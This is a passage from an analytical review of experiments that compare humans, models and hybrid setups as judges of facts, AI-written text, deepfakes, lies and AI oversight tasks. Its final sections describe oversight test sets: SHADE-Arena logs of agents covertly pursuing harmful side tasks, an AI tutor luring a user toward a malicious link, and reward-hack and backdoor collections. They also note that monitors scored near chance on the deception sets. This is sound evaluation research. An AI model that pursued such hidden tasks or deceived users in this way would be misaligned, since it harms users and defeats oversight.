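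Jain and colleagues report that the routed verdicts were significantly more accurate than the model's own (p = 0.012), and that people significantly outperformed the model on the 280 sentences (p = 0.006). Neither test accounts for the researchers having picked the cutoff on the same sentences. The tests are good evidence that people did better than the model on these sentences, but we can't tell from them how much of the 1.6-point gain would remain on new ones.

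Two other results make the gain more believable. Routing beat the model alone over a range of cutoffs below 74%, so the gain did not depend on one particular cutoff. When later raters judged the sentences again, the original cutoff gave 90.3%, so luck in the first set of human ratings is an unlikely explanation. Luck on the model's side is still possible, because the sentences, gold labels and model verdicts were the same each time. If the model happened to do unusually badly on its low-confidence sentences in this set, routing would appear to help with every new group of raters. A proper test needs new sentences, and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, have since tried routing and assistance on 1,886 items from several domains.

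### Which parts of the model's work to show

A person who receives a doubtful sentence could also use some of the model's research. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of this assistance against an unassisted group, with different people in each of the ten groups. Here are three of the groups, scored on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
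|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts followed it when it was right, but also accepted many of its mistakes. The researchers call this over-reliance and found it in three groups: those who saw the full output with the model's confidence, those who saw it without, and those who saw only the overall verdict and the confidence. Showing the confidence score didn't prevent over-reliance, though it might be expected to warn people off weak verdicts.

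Quotations without a verdict helped where the model was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. They were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine forms tested, though, one result this strong is not very surprising. If all nine had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would do as well by chance about 19% of the time.

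The researchers also tried a short debate, showing raters two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below the unassisted group's. This was a weak test of debate because the model had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as in the next longest condition.

In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings with quotations to take a majority vote. Routing the doubtful sentences to these assisted raters gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the highest in the study. The two-point improvement over 89.3% may not be due to the quotations, because the researchers had opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had more practice than the first wave.

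The later wave offers a better comparison because assisted and unassisted raters worked in the same period. Routing reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them, a difference of about four sentences. In this wave, showing the full output with confidence lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The researchers conclude that skilled raters gain less from this assistant, which is plausible, but the earlier benefit of quotations may also have been partly luck. An organization copying the design should expect most of its gain to come from routing, and should retest any assistance as its raters improve.

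### Schooling and search engines

Human scores can vary as much with education as they did with practice. For *CANDY*, a Chinese fact-checking benchmark, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 48 people, 12 at each of four education levels. They split each level into four groups: no help, the search engine Baidu, GPT-4o, or GPT-4o with web search. The test had 70 claims from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and 70 from after. GPT-4o alone scored 78% on the older claims and 71% on the newer ones.

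| Help | Claims | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 58.3% | 65.7% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Baidu | Older | 68.7% | 76.3% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | Older | 79.3% | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o with web | Older | 81.0% | 82.7% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| None | Newer | 61.7% | 66.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Baidu | Newer | 72.3% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
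| GPT-4o | Newer | 74.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o with web | Newer | 76.7% | 79.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Whether GPT-4o outperformed people at fact-checking depended on the age of the claims, people's education and whether they could use a search engine. On the older claims, GPT-4o beat unaided people at every level of education, by 5 to 20 points. On the newer claims, it beat only those with elementary or middle schooling, and people with more education scored a point or two higher. When people could use Baidu, all four education groups scored above GPT-4o on the newer claims.

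Few human fact-checkers would work without a search engine, so the Baidu rows are the more useful comparison for anyone hiring fact-checkers. But they are unfair to GPT-4o, which had no search when it was tested alone. The accuracy of GPT-4o with web search and no person is missing, so we can't tell whether the people in the best-scoring groups added anything to the model they were using.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models are better as assistants than as independent checkers, and that GPT-4o helped more than Baidu in every group. Their own figures contradict the second conclusion in two of eight cases: people with master's degrees did slightly better with Baidu on the older claims, as did undergraduates on the newer ones. GPT-4o generally helped the least educated people most. On the older claims, people with elementary schooling gained 21 points from it and ended up close to its score,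 as one would expect if they mostly adopted its verdicts. People with master's degrees gained 12 points and scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o.

All of these comparisons rest on very few people. With twelve people split over four conditions, each cell has only three, so one unusually careful person can move a figure by several points. The effect of education is better supported than any single figure, because accuracy rises with education in all eight rows.

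### Claims whose answers the model may have read

GPT-4o's fall from 78% to 71% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 70 claims. The full benchmark of about 20,000 claims gives stronger evidence of a decline. Averaged over four ways of prompting, GPT-4o scored 86.2% on claims from before its training cutoff and 76.2% on later ones. Across all the models that Guo and colleagues tested, the averages were 77.3% and 70.4%.

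Unaided people did about as well on the newer claims as on the older ones, which suggests that the model's lower score on newer claims isn't because they are harder. The model's training data may have included published refutations of some older rumors, which would inflate its score on those rumors. Or the data may have covered the surrounding facts better for older subjects, which is a real advantage that would carry over to other old claims. In either case, a company whose users ask about this morning's news should go by the score on newer claims.

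Web search makes a model's training cutoff less important, but it can leak answers too, because the model may find the fact-check that supplied the gold label. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. Search improved results only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When the researchers gave the models PolitiFact's summaries, average macro F1, a measure that gives each verdict category equal weight, rose by 233%. The task was then closer to an open-book exam than to fact-checking, because the summaries came from the organization whose verdicts the models had to match.

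Newer chatbots with search do well on recent events that reporters have already covered. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six of them 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC reports. The best got more than 90% right when the questions were multiple-choice, and 11–13% less when they had to answer in their own words. But finding a reported fact is easier than checking a rumor that nobody has investigated.

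Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests models on the harder task of checking a claim before its own article on the claim is available. Its reporters put a neutral question to several models just before publication, so the models can search the web but can't find the article. The reporters found errors about war footage, faked images and other subjects. Their list of errors doesn't give an error rate, and the charity picks claims for their news value. Still, the timing solves the leakage problem with little effort, and an experimenter could give human judges the same questions at the same moment.

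### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

Students and raters from Prolific are not professional fact-checkers. Before chatbots were an option, researchers were already asking whether amateurs could replace professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article, while a crowd of 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read only headlines and opening lines.

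The three professionals' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average rating from a politically balanced crowd of 22 people, who also saw each article's publisher, correlated at 0.66 with the professionals' average rating. Allen and colleagues report that this correlation was significantly higher than the one among the professionals.

The comparison favors the crowd because, as in the software studies that He and colleagues reexamined, a pooled rating is easier to agree with than a single one. If every pair of fact-checkers correlated at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. By the same arithmetic, the crowd's correlation with a single professional would be about 0.57. On equal terms, the crowd probably came close to a professional but did not surpass one.

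The crowd did impressively well for people who did no research. A crowd of 26 rated an article that most of the professionals considered true above one that most did not 86% of the time. The crowd's accuracy was 82.6% on articles where all three professionals agreed and 74.2% on the rest. But the professionals were unanimous on only 49.3% of the articles, so they disagreed about the "right" answer for about half of the set.

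How much professional fact-checkers disagree depends on the question. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts by the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was true. The models tested by DeVerna and colleagues had to reproduce PolitiFact's exact rating on a six-point scale, according to Stanford's account of the work, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Other professionals might have done poorly at that too, so low scores on it are weak evidence that models are worse than people.

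### Models and professional fact-checkers

The most informative recent comparison, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), measures models and professionals in the same way, by how often their verdicts agree with a fact-checker's. Users of X often ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post is true, and the study used 100 such posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and a bot from the search company Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (64.0%). Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its programming interface agreed more often, at rates that did not differ significantly from the human figure.

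*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a newer version of the work, uses 188 posts and three hired professionals. Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, that 1.4-point gap could easily be chance, so Grok-3 agreed with professionals about as often as they agreed among themselves. This is a stronger result than beating Prolific raters. It doesn't show that Grok-3 is as accurate as professionals, or more accurate, because the test only measures how closely its verdicts resemble theirs.

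Having senior experts settle disagreements can make labels firmer. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) did this for *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about the news. Specialists with fact-checking experience decided whether single claims were supported, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.39. Much of the disagreement was about how much evidence a claim needed, for example whether the evidence justified saying "most states". Senior experts then adjudicated, and the researchers scored a judge with web access, built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, against the resulting labels.

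This judge was right on 74% of about 300 claims. Calling every claim supported would have scored about 80%, because the researchers had set the share of unsupported claims at 20%. The judge was still far more useful, since its balanced accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for calling every claim supported. The published averages imply that it flagged about three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also about a quarter of the supported ones.

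Wilde and colleagues then had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of these, the judge was either right or had found a real ambiguity or technical problem. For instance, one AI answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. The specialists evidently missed some problems, but they had been told to mark ambiguous claims true, so the judge was wrong about those under the test's own rules. It may have needed a higher threshold for calling a claim false more than it needed better research. The review also covered only cases where the judge was stricter than the specialists. Reviewing claims that only the specialists had called false might have favored the specialists.

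A judge's strictness matters more in some settings than others because the share of claims that are false varies widely. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles had a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True". A judge that rejected everything would be right on the other 89%. The mix is very different among the posts that X users question. In a sample from early 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. Grok's verdicts are not gold labels, but Perplexity's model agreed with about four in five of them when it checked a smaller sample. A suspicious judge could therefore score very well on PolitiFact's archive and still wrongly reject many of the true posts that people ask about.

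## Detection experiments: machine-written text, fake media and lies

Detection experiments have unusually reliable gold labels because an experimenter who generates a fake video knows that it is fake, whereas fact-checkers often disagree about the right answer. Many experiments also report accuracy separately for fake and genuine items. The tests often contain half of each, but readers can use the separate figures to estimate how the judges would compare where fakes are rarer, assuming, as before, that each judge's error rates stay the same.

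### Ordinary readers and frequent users of language models

Most people do badly at spotting machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50–52% of the time about AI-written self-descriptions. In other studies, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, and readers judging poems were right 46.6% of the time.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) reach the same conclusion about news in *Can Humans Tell?*, but their evidence is weak. About 98% of their texts were machine-written. If people saw the texts in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants judging at least five texts each would have produced at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

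People who work with AI text every day can detect it far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid Upwork freelancers $2 per article. Five people first judged 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four of the five rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, and they flagged human articles almost as often as AI ones. The fifth, who edited AI text daily, judged almost every article correctly.

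The researchers then looked for more people who could score as well as the fifth. Ten experienced editors and writers took a short test of five difficult articles, and five passed. Four of these went on to get at least 90% of the full 60 right. They and the original high scorer formed a panel of five "experts", who judged another 240 articles without feedback. The AI articles in the later batches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and o1-Pro, which was instructed in half the cases to avoid the signs of AI writing that the experts had described.

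The panel's majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles. The researchers had used the first 60 to choose the panel's members, so the results on those overstate its accuracy, but the vote was still wrong only once on the 240 later ones. The individual experts were less reliable. One caught 59% of the AI articles overall and none of the 30 that o1-Pro had disguised, while another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles.

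Half of the articles were by AI. The table adds what the same error rates would mean for a magazine that expects AI to have written 5% of its submissions:

| Judge | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Accuracy, half AI | Accuracy, 5% AI | Share of flags that are correct, 5% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four non-experts (first 60 articles only) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 48.7% | 5% |
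| Average of five experts | 86.9% | 5.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% | 45% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 99.3% | 0% | 99.7% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Pangram (commercial detector) | 98.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 72% |
| GPTZero (commercial detector) | 85.3% | 0.7% | 92.3% | 98.6% | 87% |
| GPT-4o with its best prompt | 78.0% | 10.7% | 83.7% | 88.7% | 28% |

Russell and colleagues' conclusion that human experts outperform nearly all detectors holds for the five-person vote, which costs $10 an article. The average expert working alone did worse than Pangram on both kinds of article. A magazine that can afford only one reader per submission should therefore expect more mistakes from that reader than from the best software.

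The ranking of the two detectors also depends on the base rate. GPTZero becomes more accurate than Pangram when AI has written fewer than about one submission in ten. But this reversal depends on a difference of two articles, since Pangram wrongly flagged three of the 150 human articles and GPTZero flagged one. The panel wrongly flagged none of them, but its underlying false positive rate could still be 2%. At that rate, more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong if AI had written 5% of submissions.

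### Capping false positives

A university that fears accusing innocent students can decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, then choose the detector that misses least within that limit. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call the limit a policy cap. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and excerpts from novels, and had four models write a matching passage for each. For every cap, they moved each detector's threshold until its false positive rate fell to about that level. The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector then missed, averaged over the four models:

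| Cap on false positives | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 100% | 10.2% |

Pangram ranks first under every cap. Originality.ai ranks second under the loosest cap, GPTZero ranks second at 1%, and Originality.ai is second again at 0.5%, where GPTZero detects nothing.

GPTZero fails so abruptly because its scores cluster at the extremes. It wrongly flagged 14 of the human passages (0.71%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those 14 apparently had the same top score as the AI passages it caught, so no threshold could exclude them without excluding the AI passages too. A cap of 0.5% allows only nine false positives, so with five fewer, GPTZero would have met the cap and still caught almost 99% of the AI passages.

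A cap on the false positive rate can also be stricter than the test can measure. Jabarian and Imas report results for a cap of 0.01%, but a single false positive among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. They also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is.

Even when a detector's false positives are limited, how many AI texts it misses depends on how people prompt the AI. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a short, plain prompt. When models imitated an author's style from five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing.

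General-purpose models have since caught up with specialized detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written a text, using a simple prompt and no examples. Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialized detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. GPT-4o's poor result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a current model can do. One member of the research team works for Pangram Labs, but the finding that cheaper rivals match its product does not favor the company.

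Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 texts at $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for Pangram. Five Upwork experts would cost $10,000. But the study had no human judges, and the experts have not been tested on text from 2026 models, so nobody knows whether the experts or the software are now more accurate. The very low false positive rate may also depend on using old texts that are reliably known to be human-written. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human. Either Gemini makes more mistakes on new writing, or AI wrote some of those articles and Pangram missed them.

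### Pairs, single videos and unsuspecting viewers

Whether people or software are better at detecting fake video can depend on how the experimenter presents the clips. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Groh and colleagues (2022) compared 15,016 people with the leading detection model of the time, using videos in which software had altered a person's face. Some participants saw a real and a fake video side by side and picked the fake, while others judged one video at a time. Most participants did better than the model on pairs, but most did worse on single videos.

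Pairs are easier because viewers have evidence from two videos and don't need a threshold for calling a video fake. Under the normal model of signal detection, a judge who is right 66% of the time on single videos, with the best possible threshold and equal numbers of real and fake, would be right 72% of the time on pairs. A judge with a badly placed threshold would gain more. If both videos show the same scene, people can also compare details directly, which a model that scores each video separately cannot do.

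Software can also do better when it sees a genuine item and a fake side by side, so a fair experiment gives people and software the same format. A moderator who receives one uploaded video at a time has no genuine copy to compare it with, so scores on pairs would overstate how well the moderator will do.

Even a single-video test tells people to look for fakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports that 304 paid participants in one part of Groh and colleagues' study judged 20 single videos and averaged 66% accuracy. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), viewers who had no warning about deepfakes were right only 51% of the time. That paper lists its 51% alongside the earlier 66% for people and 65% for the model. But the model's 65% comes from a detection contest on other videos, so it can't be compared directly with either human figure.

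Warnings can also lead people to flag real videos as fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants saw four real videos and one deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice something odd than people who saw only real videos. When warned that at least one video was fake, 21.6% flagged only the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video.

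People had some ability to find the fake, but the warning also made many of them suspect real videos. Only a little over half of the participants can have picked exactly one video, so about 40% of those who did must have picked the right one, twice what guessing among five videos would give. The paper concludes that most people can't tell a deepfake from a real video, but the 21.6% looks like random guessing only because it is a share of all participants, including those who didn't pick exactly one video.

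Groh and colleagues then showed participants the model's estimate and let them revise their answers, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. When the model was wrong, its estimate often made people less accurate. Everyone who revised an answer had seen the model's estimate, so some of the gain may have come from a second chance to think.

Pooling answers can raise human scores even more than changing the format can. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), averaging everyone's answers to each clip raised the human AUROC from about 75% to about 95%. Detectors scored 100% on speech like their training data and 25% on unfamiliar speech, which is worse than guessing. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), Hasan, Saha and colleagues also averaged human ratings before comparing them with detectors. Their 271 participants each watched 20 of 320 clips, so each clip had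 about 17 ratings. The human score is therefore for a panel of about 17 people, more than most organizations would assign to one video.

### People and detectors on current video

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the most up-to-date comparison. It used seven recent video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, to make clips of a person speaking in public. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips one at a time. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes.

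The volunteers flagged 52.6% of the fake clips and 24% of the real ones. Had they flagged 24% of all clips at random, they would have caught about 24% of the fakes, less than half as many as they did. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, their accuracy would be 64%. The paper calls 52.6% "barely above chance", and its subtitle is *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. Both are too pessimistic, because 52.6% is a true positive rate, not an accuracy.

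Nine software detectors had AUROCs between 44% and 70%. The human rates correspond to an AUROC of about 71% under the equal-spread normal model, about the same as the best detector and well above most. Joining the single human point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines instead gives 64%, which is below the best detector.

The software did poorly largely because its training data was outdated. All nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of face swaps and similar edits, whereas the new clips were entirely synthetic. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one of the new generators. Its average AUROC rose from 76% to 82% on the types of scene kept for testing, and from 67% to 97% on videos by Grok Imagine, a generator it had not been trained on. Retraining on another generator's clips lowered the average. A company choosing between people and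 software should therefore test a detector with up-to-date training, and test it on generators that were not in its training data.

The choice of generators also affects how well people do. People caught 77% of the Grok fakes, their best result, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than guessing on them. People caught only 25% of the fakes that the generator LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame, about the rate at which they flagged real clips. Several detectors did well on those fakes, with AUROCs of around 80%. An experimenter could therefore make either people or detectors score higher by including more clips from one generator or the other.

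*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested trained reviewers on a larger set and found similar human error rates. Reviewers correctly identified 60.3% of the generated videos and 71.9% of the real ones, with "uncertain" counted as wrong. Their overall accuracy was 61%, but calling every video generated would have scored about 90%, because about 90% of the videos were generated.

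Fakes are much rarer in many real settings than in these experiments. If 2% of the clips on a platform were fake, the volunteers tested by Shykula and colleagues would be right about 75% of the time, but only 4% of the clips they flagged as fake would be fake. The task is easier when the speakers are familiar. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, people who watched videos of American presidents with sound recognized 85% of the real ones and 87% of the fakes. At the same 2% rate, though, only about one in ten of their flags would be correct.

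Untrained people often do no better than chance at telling fake face photographs from real ones, according to *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine studies. In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues found that software beat people on still faces, but people beat software on videos. People leaned toward calling items real and the software toward calling them fake, so lowering the share of fakes would raise people's accuracy and reduce the software's. The faces came from an older generator, so the result may not hold for newer generators.

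### Truth bias and lie bias

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Psychologists call this tendency to believe others truth bias. In signal detection terms, people have a high threshold for calling something a lie.

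Some language models judge statements truthful even more often than people do. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock collected almost 1,000 judgments from people and models. People judged 59–64% of statements truthful and were right 50–53% of the time. Models judged 67–99% truthful, depending on the prompt. A model that called 99% of statements true regardless of their content would have no ability to detect lies, but it would be 50% accurate if half the statements were lies and 89% accurate if a tenth were.

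Models can also have the opposite bias. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, on recordings and transcripts of people in 12 experiments. Michigan State University (2025), where Markowitz works, reports that the model was right about 85.8% of lies and only 19.5% of truths. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about feelings toward friends. The university counts more than 19,000 "AI participants", but these were all personas given to the same model, so the count is little evidence of how other models would do.

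These rates can be set beside those of Bond and DePaulo for different shares of lies:

| Share of lies | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Believing everyone | Believing no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 26.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 79.2% | 10% | 90% |

The model would beat people by 31 points on a test with mostly lies and lose to them by 33 points on a test with mostly truths. Yet people and the model were almost equally bad at telling lies from truths (d′ is about 0.2 for both), and nearly all of the difference in the table comes from how readily they say "lie". The comparison is rough because the human figures average many kinds of lies, while the model judged a separate set of statements.

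Markowitz and Levine found the same problem in experiments where they varied the share of lies. They had Gemini judge interviews that people had judged with over 70% accuracy in earlier research, keeping lies as common as they had been among the original interviewees. Gemini was right only 15.9% of the time. Much of this failure would not have shown up in a test with equal numbers of lies and truths.

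Adjusting the model's threshold would not make it useful, because with a d′ of 0.2 and lies making up a tenth of statements, the most accurate policy is to believe almost everyone. Current models may distinguish lies from truths better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but showing this would require a new test with separate accuracy figures for truths and lies.

Judges in lie-detection tests usually have to decide whether each statement is true, which gives them a reason to be suspicious. Markowitz and Hancock also gave GPT-4 statements without asking whether they were true, and it did not raise the possibility of deception. The viewers who missed deepfakes when nobody had warned them behaved similarly. Scores from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how often a person or model will notice a lie while doing another task.

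## Experiments that combine human and model judgments

A hybrid judge can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the model alone. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with a model's help and averaged 66% accuracy, while the model alone was right 70% of the time. An organization free to choose would have gotten more accurate answers from the model alone than from the assisted people, however well those people would have scored unaided.

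The right comparison depends on whether the organization is free to choose the judge. If the law requires a person to decide, the experiment should test whether the model's help makes that person more accurate. If the organization could give the job to either a person or a model, the hybrid is worth building only if it outperforms the better of the two.

### Beating the human and beating both

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human-AI combinations with people alone and with the better of people or AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone. On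 tasks where people chose among fixed options, as judges usually do, this shortfall was 0.27.

The average covers two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by an effect size of 0.46 when people were better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows this contrast using the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on different tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

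In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, so the results are mostly about assistance and provide little evidence about routing. The stricter comparison is also slightly biased against hybrids, because researchers pick the better judge using the same noisy scores they then compare with the hybrid's. If a person and a model are equally accurate and each score has a standard error of three points, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This bias matters less when one judge is much more accurate than the other.

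Most of the experiments predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and finds a similar pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so for the other 91% we can't tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

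In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The comparison with the better judge showed no clear sign of this pattern. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the checks on their work covered only 30 papers at each stage. The averages also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so they are a weak guide to any particular kind of oversight.

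### A model far ahead of its human partners

Xu and colleagues tested hybrid judges on 1,886 items from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its verdict was the majority vote of 20 samples. Three to five laypeople answered each item. On 952 held-out items, the model scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9% and individual laypeople 43.5%. The best rule for routing items to the model or to people scored 69.3%.

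That gain over the model is four items. The researchers estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The result is compatible with routing helping slightly, having no effect or doing slight harm.

The model's 19-point lead over the human majority is partly due to how the datasets were chosen. One criterion was evidence that AI does much better than laypeople on them. The researchers also excluded from the routing tests a set of short factual questions, SimpleQA Verified, on which the model scored 98.3%. Including them would have made little difference to the comparison. The model would have scored 73.6% and still led by 18.6 points, and routing could have corrected at most three more answers, because the model made only three errors on the set's 180 test questions. But the exclusion does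 mean that the scores cover only tasks on which the model made enough errors for a second judge to be useful.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. SHADE-Arena consists of records of AI agents given a secret harmful task alongside their official one. Xu and colleagues asked judges whether the agent's behavior was suspicious, but labeled a record deceptive only if the agent had completed the secret task. A judge who noticed a failed attempt would therefore lose a point. Answering "suspicious" every time would have scored 67% on the full set, while on the test portion the model scored 57.8% and the human majority 42.2%. On SHADE-Arena and the two other deception sets, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. Labels that don't match the question may be part of the reason.

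#### Help on the items where the model was unsure

The researchers also tried assisting people on the items where the model was least confident, 122 of which were in the test portion. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The accuracy of individual people rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

Assistance helped much less when people's answers were pooled. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 35.2% without help to 38.5% with it, or from 43 correct items to 47. The model alone got 46 right. Voting added 6.8 points when people worked unassisted but only 0.2 points when they had help. The most likely explanation is that people who had all read the same two suggestions tended to make the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

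Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's verdict was correct, but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, though people did no worse on the model's errors than they had without help.

Another form of assistance split each item into subtasks and asked people only about those on which the model was unsure. This method gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception items in the subset, whereas random yes-or-no guessing would have got about half of them right. In one of these items, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model split the item into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was trying to deceive the user.

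### Datasets chosen because the model struggled

Shi and colleagues built a larger test around safety, with 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 human raters. The tasks included judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction and whether an AI's last message was deceptive. Unassisted committees of three raters scored 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, voting over five samples, scored 65.3%, and an oracle router choosing between the two would have scored 78.0%.

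People look far stronger here than in the previous study, but the researchers included a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on a sample of it. They excluded a test of spotting backdoors in code, on which the screening model scored 95.8%, and a collection of reward hacks, on which it scored 96%. This rule lowers the model's score directly, but lowers the human score only to the extent that people find the same tasks hard. The near-tie is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were selected. It applies to oversight tasks that are still difficult for models, where a second judge is most needed, and can't show whether people or models are better at finding backdoors.

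Having so few raters also makes some of the results look stronger than they are. Eleven people gave all the unassisted verdicts on the robot items, about 175 each, so the human score on those items depends heavily on who they were.

### Assistance that passes on the model's errors

In a form of assistance called Top-N, Shi and colleagues had Sonnet offer up to three candidate answers with short reasons. They hid its confidence and shuffled the candidates so that raters would not simply take the first. Committee accuracy hardly changed overall, going from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

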